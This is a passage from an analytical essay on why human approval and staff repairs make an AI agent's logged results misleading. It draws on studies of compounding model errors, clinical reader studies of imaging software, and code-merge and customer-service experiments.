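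The quadratic bound is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that a learner that sees only recordings of the expert can avoid it by training with a standard objective called log loss. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert can then grow linearly with task length, or not at all if the total reward for a task is capped. The proof assumes, among other things, that the class of possible learners includes one that matches the expert exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as tasks got longer.

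These theorems concern how a learner trains, and organisations often don't train their agents on approvers' corrections. The part that still applies is the difference between errors in situations a competent person has kept in order and errors in situations the agent has created. Foster and colleagues confirm that the older bound is tight for someone who knows only the error rate in the expert's situations. An organisation with careful approvers and a good approval record is in roughly that position.

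### Models that err more after their own errors

At each step, a language model's input includes the earlier part of its run, along with any mistakes it made there. Sinha and colleagues tested whether these mistakes make further ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of several common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

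Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To see why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn on whether the model correctly updated the previous total, so an existing error in that total did not count against it.

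Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly but still did worse when the history contained mistakes. An approver who corrects each step produces a history much like the error-free one, which in this experiment made non-reasoning models look considerably more reliable than they were when the history included their own mistakes.

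Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern in their input. The software also removes earlier reasoning from the input, so each turn gets a fresher start. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

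Many agents now run on reasoning models, so this particular effect may matter less than it did. But addition is an unusually forgiving test because a wrong total doesn't change which word comes next, whereas an agent that has wrongly cancelled a subscription can't restore it just by reasoning afresh. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in each resembled this kind of repetition, though they acknowledge that deciding which steps are wrong in such tasks is subjective.

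Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looks for a similar pattern in 7,003 runs by 22 models on 108 office and software tasks. Lee counts a tool as usual for a task if it appears in more than half of the successful runs. After a call to a tool outside that set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. When the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, its successful and failed runs kept to the usual tools equally well through the first half, and a clear difference appeared only about three quarters of the way through. If that holds generally, an agent's clean early steps are weak evidence of how it will finish.

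Lee concludes that drift causes failure. His comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks as explanations, but some of the drift could be a result of the run going wrong, since a run that has already gone wrong may need unusual tools to recover. Using an unusual tool is also not necessarily a mistake.

Errors can also pass from one task to the next. Some agents store records of past runs and consult them later, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) warns that these records can preserve wrong actions even after the rule that led to them is gone. People correct the runs stored during an approval stage, but after promotion the agent starts adding uncorrected runs, so it may get worse in a way that no test at the time of promotion would detect.

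### Longer tasks in chat than through the API

Anthropic's published usage figures seem to show how much a person's feedback adds. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations from the company's chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. All came from one week in November 2025. The report estimated how long each type of task would take a person and fitted a straight line to the success rates by task length. Through the API, success fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In chat, the line reached 50% at about 19 hours.

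For comparison, Anthropic (2026) cites 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample. The figure comes from METR, which measures AI models on a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic suggests that chat users split a large task into smaller steps and correct the model between them. If so, the effect would be the same as that of an approver's corrections, and much larger than a typical difference between two generations of models.

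The evidence for the size of the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours is weak, however. Claude judged from the transcripts whether it had succeeded and estimated the human working times. Appel and colleagues compared the chat ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and they aimed for measures that were directionally right, not exact. An error that nobody had noticed by the end of a conversation could easily be counted as a success.

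The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation. Average success in chat was 67%, and the average task was about 3 hours long. A line from there to 50% at 19 hours falls by only about one percentage point per hour, so if the ratings were five points too generous, success would drop to 50% roughly five hours earlier.

The two groups of users also did different work. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 52% of API use and 36% of chat use, while teaching and coursework made up 4% of API use and 16% of chat use. On both platforms, people chose tasks they expected to go well. Each API record is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so the API figures don't measure how well an agent works through a whole task alone. An unknown part of the gap comes from comparing these fragments with complete conversations.

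### A simulated purchasing agent with fewer human steps

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) vary the amount of human involvement while keeping the work the same. They use a public log of 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company, which records steps such as creating an order, receiving goods and clearing an invoice. Their simulated agent is a simple statistical rule, not a language model. For each situation, it picks the step that most often followed in the earliest 80% of cases. They test it on the remaining 20%.

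The agent passes a step to a person if the situation is rare, if the sums involved are large, or if past cases went in too many different directions from that point. Pal and Bhattacharya loosened this last condition in stages:

| Human touches per case | Accuracy of the agent's own steps | Cases completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% |
| 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% |

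A case counts as safely completed if every step the agent took matches what the company did next. Steps passed to a person automatically count as correct. Removing about one handoff to a person per case therefore lowered safe completion by ten points, partly because the agent took more steps and partly because the added steps were harder to predict.

The simulation can't show how the agent would cope with its own mistakes. After each step, it takes the next situation from the historical log regardless of what the agent chose, as if an approver had corrected any mistake. A mismatch with the log also isn't necessarily harmful, since a purchasing clerk may have had more than one acceptable next step.

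Pal and Bhattacharya checked the multiplication formula against their results by multiplying the estimated success rates of the steps in each case, as if the steps were independent. This predicted safe completion rates of 52.0%, 40.4% and 35.4%. The actual rates were higher at every setting, by nearly ten points at the loosest, because an agent that was right at one step of a routine case tended to be right at the others.

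## What clinical studies show when AI is measured alone and with a reader

Pal and Bhattacharya could vary how much of the work people did, but they had to treat the company's past choices as the right answers. Medical imaging allows a better comparison. A scan stays the same whoever looks at it, so researchers can have software read it alone, a clinician read it alone, and a clinician read it with the software's output. They can check all three readings against an independent diagnosis, such as a biopsy or an ultrasound. An agent's approval record gives at most one of these three results.

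Most studies report sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom a reading flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom a reading clears. A reader can raise sensitivity by flagging more people, so many studies also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher suspicion score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

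### How a reader study works

The usual design is the multi-reader multi-case study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends it for software that marks suspicious places on images. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes the main steps:

1. Researchers collect scans and establish whether each patient has the disease.
2. Several clinicians, called readers, interpret the scans without the software.
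3. The same readers interpret the same scans with the software. If they are meant to see its output from the start, this happens in a separate session at least four weeks away, so that they don't remember the scans. If the software is meant as a second look, they see its output straight after their unaided reading.
4. Researchers randomise the order of readers, scans and conditions, then compare the results.

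In a fully crossed study, every reader interprets every scan, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of scans. Researchers often add scans from patients with the disease, because a realistic sample might contain very few. The FDA warns that this probably changes how readers perform. A radiologist who finds cancer in every third scan may look harder than one who finds it in every hundredth.

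The FDA treats this comparison of readers as separate from the test of the software by itself. Its companion guidance on what manufacturers should submit has separate sections on standalone and clinical performance assessment, and lists both under the product's labelling. For some of these devices, regulations also require evidence that the software improves readers' performance, which is sensible because clinicians will use it as an aid. But an organisation that lets an agent act unsupervised because of its approval record is relying on results achieved with human review to justify use without it.

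### Brain haemorrhage: readers make weak software look strong

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products that detect bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed a haemorrhage. It compared the products' results with the reports written by the hospital's own radiologists. An on-call doctor, usually a trainee, reads each scan first, and a board-certified radiologist reads it again within a few days.

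The first readers found 86.4% of the haemorrhages and the second readers found 95.5%. Two of the three AI products found 61.4% and 63.6%, and the third, made by Aidoc, found 90.3%. Aidoc's rate was not reliably different from the first readers' rate and was below the second readers'. All three products had clearance in the United States and Europe. The makers of the two weaker products asked to stay anonymous.

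Järlevi and colleagues then calculated what a reader and a product would find together. They counted a haemorrhage as found if either one had found it, and they assumed that readers would dismiss every false alarm. By this rule, the first readers reach about 90% with the weakest product and 96% with Aidoc. (One of the paper's counts implies 88% for the weakest product, because it credits the software with three of the haemorrhages that first readers missed instead of six.)

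These two products' sensitivities differ by 29 percentage points alone but by only six to eight with a reader. A hospital that saw only the combined results would have little reason to suspect that one of them misses 68 of 176 haemorrhages by itself. A retailer that compares two agents by their results under approval could overlook a weak agent in the same way, since good approvers bring both close to their own level.

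Järlevi and colleagues say the combined figures are a best case, because real readers grow tired of alerts and sometimes trust the software too much. All the sensitivities may also be slightly too high, because the researchers re-examined only the 385 scans that at least one reader or product had called positive or doubtful, and not the 3,517 that all of them had called negative. A scan with a haemorrhage that all five missed therefore counts as healthy, just as a wrong refund counts as a success if nobody notices it.

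### Prostate cancer: software does better without its readers

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*. They recruited 61 readers in 17 countries and used scans of 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The software combined the five best algorithms from an international competition. Each reader read 60 scans, half with the software and half without it, then read them all again after four weeks with the conditions swapped. In the aided readings, they saw a map of suspected tumours and a score from 1 to 10.

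The readers' AUROC was 0.882 without the software and 0.916 with it. The software alone scored 0.947, so using it raised the readers' score by only about half the difference between their unaided score and the software's.

Readers took some account of the software. In a third of the readings, a reader scored the same scan differently with and without it, and in 17% the change crossed the line between a positive and a negative result. Non-experts gained about three times as much from the software as experts did. Twilt and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow its advice but often keep their own false findings because they are reluctant to miss a cancer. They also think that longer training with the scores might have helped.

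Some features of the study favoured the software. It had already performed well on patients from the same pool, and only one of the four hospitals was new to it, while the readers used an unfamiliar online workstation. Clinicians' original readings also helped decide which men had a biopsy, so some of the reference diagnoses are selective labels. For men without a biopsy, the researchers required at least three years of follow-up without significant cancer.

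### Bowel obstruction in children: the answer depends on the case mix

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap in sensitivity. In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into the next and can lose its blood supply. Doctors confirm it by ultrasound, but they often take an X-ray first. Lee and colleagues tested software on X-rays of 158 young children, 49 of whom had the condition. Two trainees and an experienced paediatric radiologist read the same X-rays unaided and then, six months later, with the software's scores and heatmaps.

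The software alone had a sensitivity of 81.7%. The radiologists averaged 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. Of the 49 affected children, the software alone flagged about 40, and the average radiologist using it flagged about 23.

The aided radiologists had a specificity of 93.0%, compared with 81.7% for the software alone. Among the 109 children without the condition, they raised about eight false alarms and the software raised 20. Most of the improvement over unaided reading came from the first-year trainee, whose specificity rose from 55.0% to 92.7%. The software did not help the radiologists find more of the children who had the condition.

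Whether the software or the aided radiologist makes fewer mistakes depends on the patients. The software is wrong for 18.3% of children whether or not they have the condition. The aided radiologists are wrong for 52.4% of affected children and 7.0% of the others, so if a share π of the children is affected, their error rate is

0.524π + 0.070(1 − π).

The aided radiologists and the software would have the same error rate, 18.3%, if about a quarter of the children were affected. In the study, 31% were affected, and the software made slightly fewer errors than the aided radiologists. If only 10% were affected, the aided radiologists would be wrong for 11.5% of the children and the software still for 18.3%. Error rates also don't reflect how serious each error is. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary ultrasound, while a missed case can be fatal.

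The study was small, and the difference in AUROC between the software (0.862) and the aided radiologists (0.792) could be due to chance. Part of the gap in sensitivity may also come from the radiologists demanding stronger evidence before they called a scan positive. That would lead to more missed cases and fewer false alarms even if they could tell sick children from healthy ones as well as the software could.

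### The same fracture software on two groups of patients

The standalone results of AI software can change even if the software does not. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) studied fracture detection at a Budapest hospital during two periods of about two weeks each. In November 2023, radiologists worked without the software, and the researchers ran it on the stored X-rays afterwards. In February 2024, radiologists could choose to look at its output.

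The software alone found 87.8% of fractures in November and 93.5% in February, so the share it missed fell by almost half. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Gurabi and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that the algorithm became more robust and that detection improved once the software was part of the clinical workflow.

A difference in patients is a better explanation, since no patient was in both the November and February groups. The standalone result uses only the software's output, which doesn't depend on whether a radiologist can see it. Gurabi and colleagues name a single version of the software and report no retraining between the two periods.

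The reason the February patients were easier for the software is less clear. The number of fractures per injured patient hardly changed (1.45 in November and 1.40 in February), so the improvement probably didn't come from having fewer patients with several fractures, where the software sometimes draws one box around two neighbouring ones. Merged boxes also can't explain why the software found at least one fracture in a larger share of injured patients, with sensitivity rising from 90.4% to 95.6%.

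The affected bones may have differed. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of software that reads CT scans and found sensitivities of 82% for the spine, 90% for the skull and 92% for the ribs. If sensitivity varies as much on ordinary X-rays, a change in the mix of injuries could move the overall rate by a few points. This remains a guess, because Gurabi and colleagues didn't break down their results by bone or type of fracture. The radiologists' own sensitivity rose only from 89% to 90%, even though they had the software available in February, which suggests that the cases had not become much easier for people. The software or the way it received the images may also have changed without being reported.

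The result of a standalone test can also depend on which cases it used. In the review by Husarek and colleagues, pooled sensitivity was 94% when studies tested software on data from the team or hospital that had developed it, and 85% on outside data. For commercial products it was 77%. Testing an agent without approvers removes their contribution from the result, but an organisation still needs to test the agent on cases like those it will handle after promotion.

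### When review makes a good system look worse

The prostate study supports the main objection to the claim that approval makes an agent look better than it is. If approvers reject correct proposals or introduce errors into them often enough, the supervised results understate the agent's ability, and an organisation that keeps approval in place gets worse decisions.

As before, e is the standalone error rate. Let c be the share of wrong proposals that approvers put right, and s the share of correct proposals that they spoil. For a task with a single decision, the error rate after review is

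q = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

Here a rejected refund counts as an error if the customer was entitled to the money. Review lowers the error rate only if ec > (1 − e)s, or

c / s > (1 − e) / e.

If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, approvers improve its results only if they fix errors at more than four times the rate at which they spoil correct work. If it is wrong 1% of the time, that ratio must exceed 99. Approvers who fix 60% of errors and spoil 2% of correct proposals would help any agent that is wrong more than about 3% of the time and harm any that is wrong less often. The objection therefore gets stronger as the agent improves, which is also when an organisation is most likely to consider promoting it.

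In the Budapest results for February, the radiologists' reports included 37 fractures that the software had missed and left out 57 that it had detected. Nobody recorded when radiologists looked at the software's output, so they may have overruled it in some of those 57 cases and never opened it in others. The radiologists' overall shortfall was much smaller when Gurabi and colleagues counted patients instead of fractures, with sensitivity at 95.6% for the software and 95.1% for the radiologists.

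Reviewers can also adopt a system's mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on language models listened to a random selection of the consultations and suggested diagnoses. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it.

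The assistant also ran in the background during the other consultations, where doctors could not see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, but the 38.8% shows that doctors often made the same mistake as the software without seeing its suggestion. Measuring agreement only when the suggestions were visible would have made all of it look like deference to the software.

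The table sets the aided results beside the standalone ones.

| Task and measure | Software alone | Reader with software | Reader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage, weakest product, sensitivity | 61.4% | about 90% (calculated) | 86.4% |
| Brain haemorrhage, Aidoc, sensitivity | 90.3% | 96.0% (calculated) | 86.4% |
| Prostate cancer, AUROC | 0.947 | 0.916 | 0.882 |
| Intussusception, sensitivity | 81.7% | 47.6% | 49.7% |
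| Intussusception, specificity | 81.7% | 93.0% | 77.1% |
| Fractures in February, sensitivity | 93.5% | 90.0% | not measured |
| Fractures in February, specificity | 94.6% | 96.7% | not measured |

The aided result is higher than the standalone result in four rows and lower in three, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well the software performs alone. A 5% error rate after review could come from an agent that is wrong 20% of the time and approvers who fix three quarters of its errors, or from an agent that is wrong 1% of the time and approvers who fix none of its errors and spoil 4% of its correct work.

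Radiologists can change a result more than most approvers can, because they examine the whole scan and can report something the software never marked. An approver mostly responds to the proposed action. In single decisions, approvers who override few proposals can't raise or lower the error rate much, which is why few rejections gave narrow bounds for the refund agent.

If a second check of the rejections and edits shows that many were wrong, the organisation has a reason to retrain its approvers or give them better information, and perhaps to remove them. To choose between these, it would need to compare the agent's original proposals with the right answers, because results with approvers, whether good or disappointing, don't show how well the agent would do alone.

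### Testing a system as it will be used

Researchers can test a medical device without a clinician's reading if it is meant to work that way. In a 2018 trial of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, primary care staff photographed patients' retinas and the software returned a result without a specialist interpreting the pictures. A separate reading centre provided the reference diagnoses. Because the trial took place in ordinary clinics, it could also reveal practical problems, such as photographs too poor for the software to grade. The FDA authorised the system that year.

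In the imaging tasks above, software still mostly works as an aid. Husarek and colleagues note that current rules allow fracture software only as support for human readers. Järlevi and colleagues plan to introduce Aidoc's product alongside their radiologists and expect it to do somewhat worse in practice than in their calculations. Twilt and colleagues say that a lack of prospective evidence, along with ethical and regulatory obstacles, holds back standalone use in prostate imaging. They suggest letting software diagnose alone only when its confidence is high, with readers and other specialists still involved before any biopsy.

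The FDA points out that trials under real conditions may need an impractically large number of patients when the disease is rare. Jarmak raises the same problem for agents whose serious failures are rare.

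## Follow-up work by staff hides the cost of wrong actions

In the imaging studies, researchers checked each reading against an independent diagnosis. An organisation reviewing its agent usually looks at the final state of each case, and by then staff may have corrected the agent's mistakes. For example, a clerk may have answered a customer whom the agent's email confused, an accounts assistant may have filled in a field the agent left blank or reversed a duplicate payment it sent, or a programmer may have finished the agent's code. If the organisation records the outcome after this work, it counts a wrong action as a success.

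Repairs by staff are harder to detect in the log than rejections. A rejected refund has no recorded outcome, which leaves a visible gap. But when a clerk corrects a wrong refund the day after it was approved, the log shows an approval and a satisfied customer, with no sign that the clerk produced that result.

### Outcomes before and after repair

Three quantities matter for every action that takes effect:

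- B, the outcome before repair, is 1 if the action was wrong when it took effect and 0 if it was right.
- A, the outcome after repair, is 1 if the case is still wrong when somebody records the outcome, and 0 otherwise.
- M is the number of minutes staff spend dealing with the consequences, including staff outside the team that runs the agent.

A promotion decision needs B and M, but an ordinary log holds only A. If staff repair a share h of the wrong actions before the count and never spoil a correct one, then

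average of A = (1 − h) × average of B.

The retailer's approvers let through 22 wrong refunds out of 8,112. If staff fix half of those errors before the month's count, the record shows 11 wrong refunds, or 0.14%.

| What happened to the agent's 110 wrong proposals | Number | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| An approver stopped the refund | 88 | A rejection and no outcome |
| The refund went out and staff repaired it before the count | 11 | An approval and a good outcome |
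| The refund went out and was still wrong at the count | 11 | An approval and a wrong refund |

The agent's standalone error rate is 1.34%, about ten times the recorded rate. Approvers reduce the recorded rate by a factor of five, and repair by staff reduces it by a further factor of two.

Repair also makes unreliable the bounds on the error rate that the retailer could otherwise calculate from its rejections. From this log, an analyst would conclude that between 11 and 99 of the 8,200 proposals were wrong, or 0.13% to 1.21%, but the true rate is outside that range.

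The time staff spend on repairs is easy to overlook. If each repair takes half an hour, the 11 repairs take five and a half hours a month, or about 2.4 seconds per approved refund. Repair time also varies greatly between mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a coding agent may fail through a small syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of a project, and that both count as the same failure in a pass-or-fail score. A programmer can fix the syntax error in a minute but may never recover the branch. Their list of costly actions includes refunds and charges that were wrong by more than double the correct amount.

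### How much work unfinished code leaves

The best measurements come from software, because anyone can inspect the code after the agent finishes. A developer or agent proposes a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

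They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish each of the 15. Four had passed every test, but even these needed about 26 minutes each, a third of the average time a developer had spent on a task from scratch. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. If developers had finished all 15 and their team had logged each task when the code shipped, the record would show 15 completed tasks but not the roughly ten and a half hours spent finishing them.

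METR calls these time estimates very rough. Its researchers made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without input from the projects' own developers. Both projects also set higher standards for tests and documentation than many companies would.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who had written them. The requests addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions with automatic tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, so some of their rejections reflect taste or inconsistency. Even after METR adjusted for this, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

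Across all attempts, the maintainers' adjusted score was 24 percentage points lower than the test score. METR assumed that maintainers would also reject anything that failed the tests, and a small check supported this. Maintainers rejected some code only for its style, but they rejected other code because it broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a pull request after review, so METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The study is still close to the right test for deciding whether to let an agent act unsupervised, because an agent that merges its own code gets no reviewer's comments either. The size of the gap may be out of date, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

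An action can be wrong even if nobody repaired it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow software. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload.

An agent can still be worth using after the repair work is counted. *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional tasks, estimates the savings when an expert reviews the model's output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task personally if the model still falls short. In the scenarios it analyses, models could save experts time and money.

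### When staff take over a customer's chat

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an agent that handled standard queries, while 345 others worked without it. Workers took over from the agent in 65% of the 11,069 chats it handled. Because they stepped in during the chat, this was partly correction midway through a task, but the agent's earlier messages had already reached the customer and needed putting right.

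The table compares these chats with similar ones that a person handled from start to finish. Repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Customers gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a query beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
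| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

In the largest group of takeovers, 4,879 chats, the agent's failure shows up only in how long they took. A company that recorded only ratings and repeat contacts would find nothing wrong with these chats. Workers were less able to repair the agent's failures once customers were frustrated. They wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to workers being called in too late.

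When nobody took over, customers came back no more often than after a chat with a person, which counts in the agent's favour. But the researchers could match chats only on recorded characteristics. The chats the agent finished alone were probably easier than their matches, and those it failed were probably harder. The results therefore don't show how the agent would have done on the other 65% if nobody had been available to take over.

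### Which repairs end with approval

An approver who has just read a case can often repair a mistake without opening a ticket. For example, she might approve a refund, notice that the agent's email names the wrong product, and write to the customer herself. Once the agent can act without approval, nobody reads the case at that point, so these repairs stop.

Complaints, disputed payments and audits still lead to repairs, but later. A customer has to notice the error on a bank statement, or an accountant has to find it at the end of the quarter. A clerk who has never seen the case must then work out what happened.

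Suppose approvers made eight of the retailer's 11 repairs and the other three followed complaints. Staff then repair three of every 22 wrong refunds in time because of complaints. If that share stays the same after promotion, staff repair 15 of the 110 wrong refunds before the month's count, which leaves 95, compared with 11 under approval. The number left would probably be lower than 95, because some customers whom the approver used to help would now complain.

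Complaints also reveal underpayments more reliably than overpayments, because a customer who receives 20 dollars too much has no reason to write in. An agent that tends to overpay could run for months with few complaints, until an audit finds the losses.

Extra work may also fall on staff whose hours nobody compares with the system's results. Commonwealth Bank in Australia planned to cut 45 call-centre jobs after it introduced an automated voice system, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. According to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the bank later had to concede that calls had risen and that managers were using overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It reversed the cuts. TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* reports that the staff union also disputes the claimed reduction. Neither article shows that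 the system's mistakes caused the extra calls, so the case is weak evidence that staff were repairing those mistakes.

### Is repair just normal work?

Clerks and programmers also make mistakes, which their colleagues fix. One could object that fixing mistakes is part of running any refund desk, that staff would keep doing it once the agent acts without approval, and that it shouldn't count against the agent.

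Studies of merged code offer some support for this. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests were directly fixed by a later pull request within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same project, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). On these figures, people's work would have needed over a third fewer fixes than agents' work did, and the remaining fixes to agents' work are ordinary upkeep.

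The counts are minimums because they exclude slower fixes and those that developers made as part of other work. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a team that stopped counting after seven days would miss the other half. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues recorded who wrote each fix but not who noticed the fault, so this figure doesn't show how often agents found their own mistakes.

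Agents do better on other measures. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 files written by agents and 508 written by people in the same projects for at least six months. The agents' files received 181 bug fixes, and the people's files 284. People made 83% of all later changes to the agents' files, but the most common kind of change added a feature, which is normal development. Sawada and colleagues caution that developers may leave agents' code alone because they find it hard to understand, or because nobody uses it.

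Results of this kind depend heavily on method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines of code, written by agents and people. Code from agents that work under supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unmodified for longer than people's code. Code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the analysis treated every line as independent, but in only three when it allowed for lines in the same project changing together. People made most of the later changes to agents' code under every method. A retailer measuring repairs faces similar choices about what counts as a repair, how long to wait and whom to credit.

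Comparing an agent with people helps an organisation decide whether the agent should do a clerk's work, but deciding whether to remove approval requires comparing the same agent with and without an approver. Even if every kind of repair continues at the same rate, removing approval raises the number of wrong refunds that take effect from 22 to 110 a month. If staff still repair half of them, at half an hour each, they spend 27.5 hours a month on repairs instead of 5.5, and 55 wrong refunds remain at the count instead of 11.

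Removing approval could still be worthwhile. If approving a refund takes a minute, approvals take about 137 hours a month, so removing them would save around 115 hours overall but leave 44 more uncorrected refunds. If the approvers' own repairs also stop, as in the earlier example, the increase could be as high as 84. The retailer can't work out either figure from a log that records only how cases ended.

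## Hard cases sent to people change the mix the agent is tested on

Besides the 8,200 refund requests that reach the agent each month, the retailer has 1,800 hard ones that staff keep. With error rates of 1% on easy requests and 15% on hard ones, the agent's overall rate depends on which requests the retailer counts:

| Requests | Easy | Hard | Agent's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8,200 the agent received | 8,000 | 200 | 80 + 30 = 110 | 1.34% |
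| All 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80 + 300 = 380 | 3.8% |

The agent is the same in both rows. Its error rate almost triples because hard requests make up 20% of all requests but only 2.4% of those the agent received. A retailer that checked every proposal perfectly, including the rejected ones, would still calculate an error rate of 1.34% from its record.

The routing also distorts comparisons between the agent and staff. Suppose staff mishandle 0.5% of easy requests and 8% of hard ones, both lower rates than the agent's. During the approval stage they handle only hard requests, so their measured error rate is 8%, about six times the agent's. If each handled all 10,000 requests, staff would make 200 mistakes and the agent 380.

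### How cases end up with people

Some routing follows written rules. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* describes how the software company Intercom reports on Fin, its customer service agent. A business can set Fin to pass certain topics to a person or start a fixed workflow before Fin can answer, and staff can step into a conversation. Until mid-2026, Intercom's reports did not separate these conversations from the ones Fin had a chance to answer.

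In Sher's example, Fin is active in 750 of a business's conversations, gets a chance to answer in 500, and resolves 250. Intercom used to divide the 250 by 750, which gave a resolution rate of 33%. It now divides by 500, which gives 50%, and calls this a truer reflection of Fin's performance. That is correct for the conversations Fin could answer. If the business dropped its escalation rules, Fin might resolve all or none of the 250 conversations it had no chance to answer, so its rate over the 750 could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

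Elsewhere, people use their own judgment to route cases, as when a dispatcher sorts the inbox or, as at Taobao, workers take over a chat with an awkward customer. People may also steer cases because someone will judge the results. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. The report cards helped match patients with hospitals, but they also led providers to select their patients, and on balance health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. A team that wants its agent promoted has a similar reason to keep difficult customers away from it.

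Users also choose what to bring to an agent, as Anthropic's chat and API customers did. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a survey of experienced developers, 33 responses called simple tasks suitable for agents and one called them unsuitable. Three responses called complex tasks suitable and 16 called them unsuitable. Eight responses called high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work unsuitable, and none called it suitable. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks when they worked on production software. One participant in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) chose a project-planning task because it suited AI best and said he would not trust AI with debugging.

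Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they sometimes work without an agent. The most common reason, given by 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they keep a task when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. If they judge this well, they are withholding the tasks on which the agent would need the most help.

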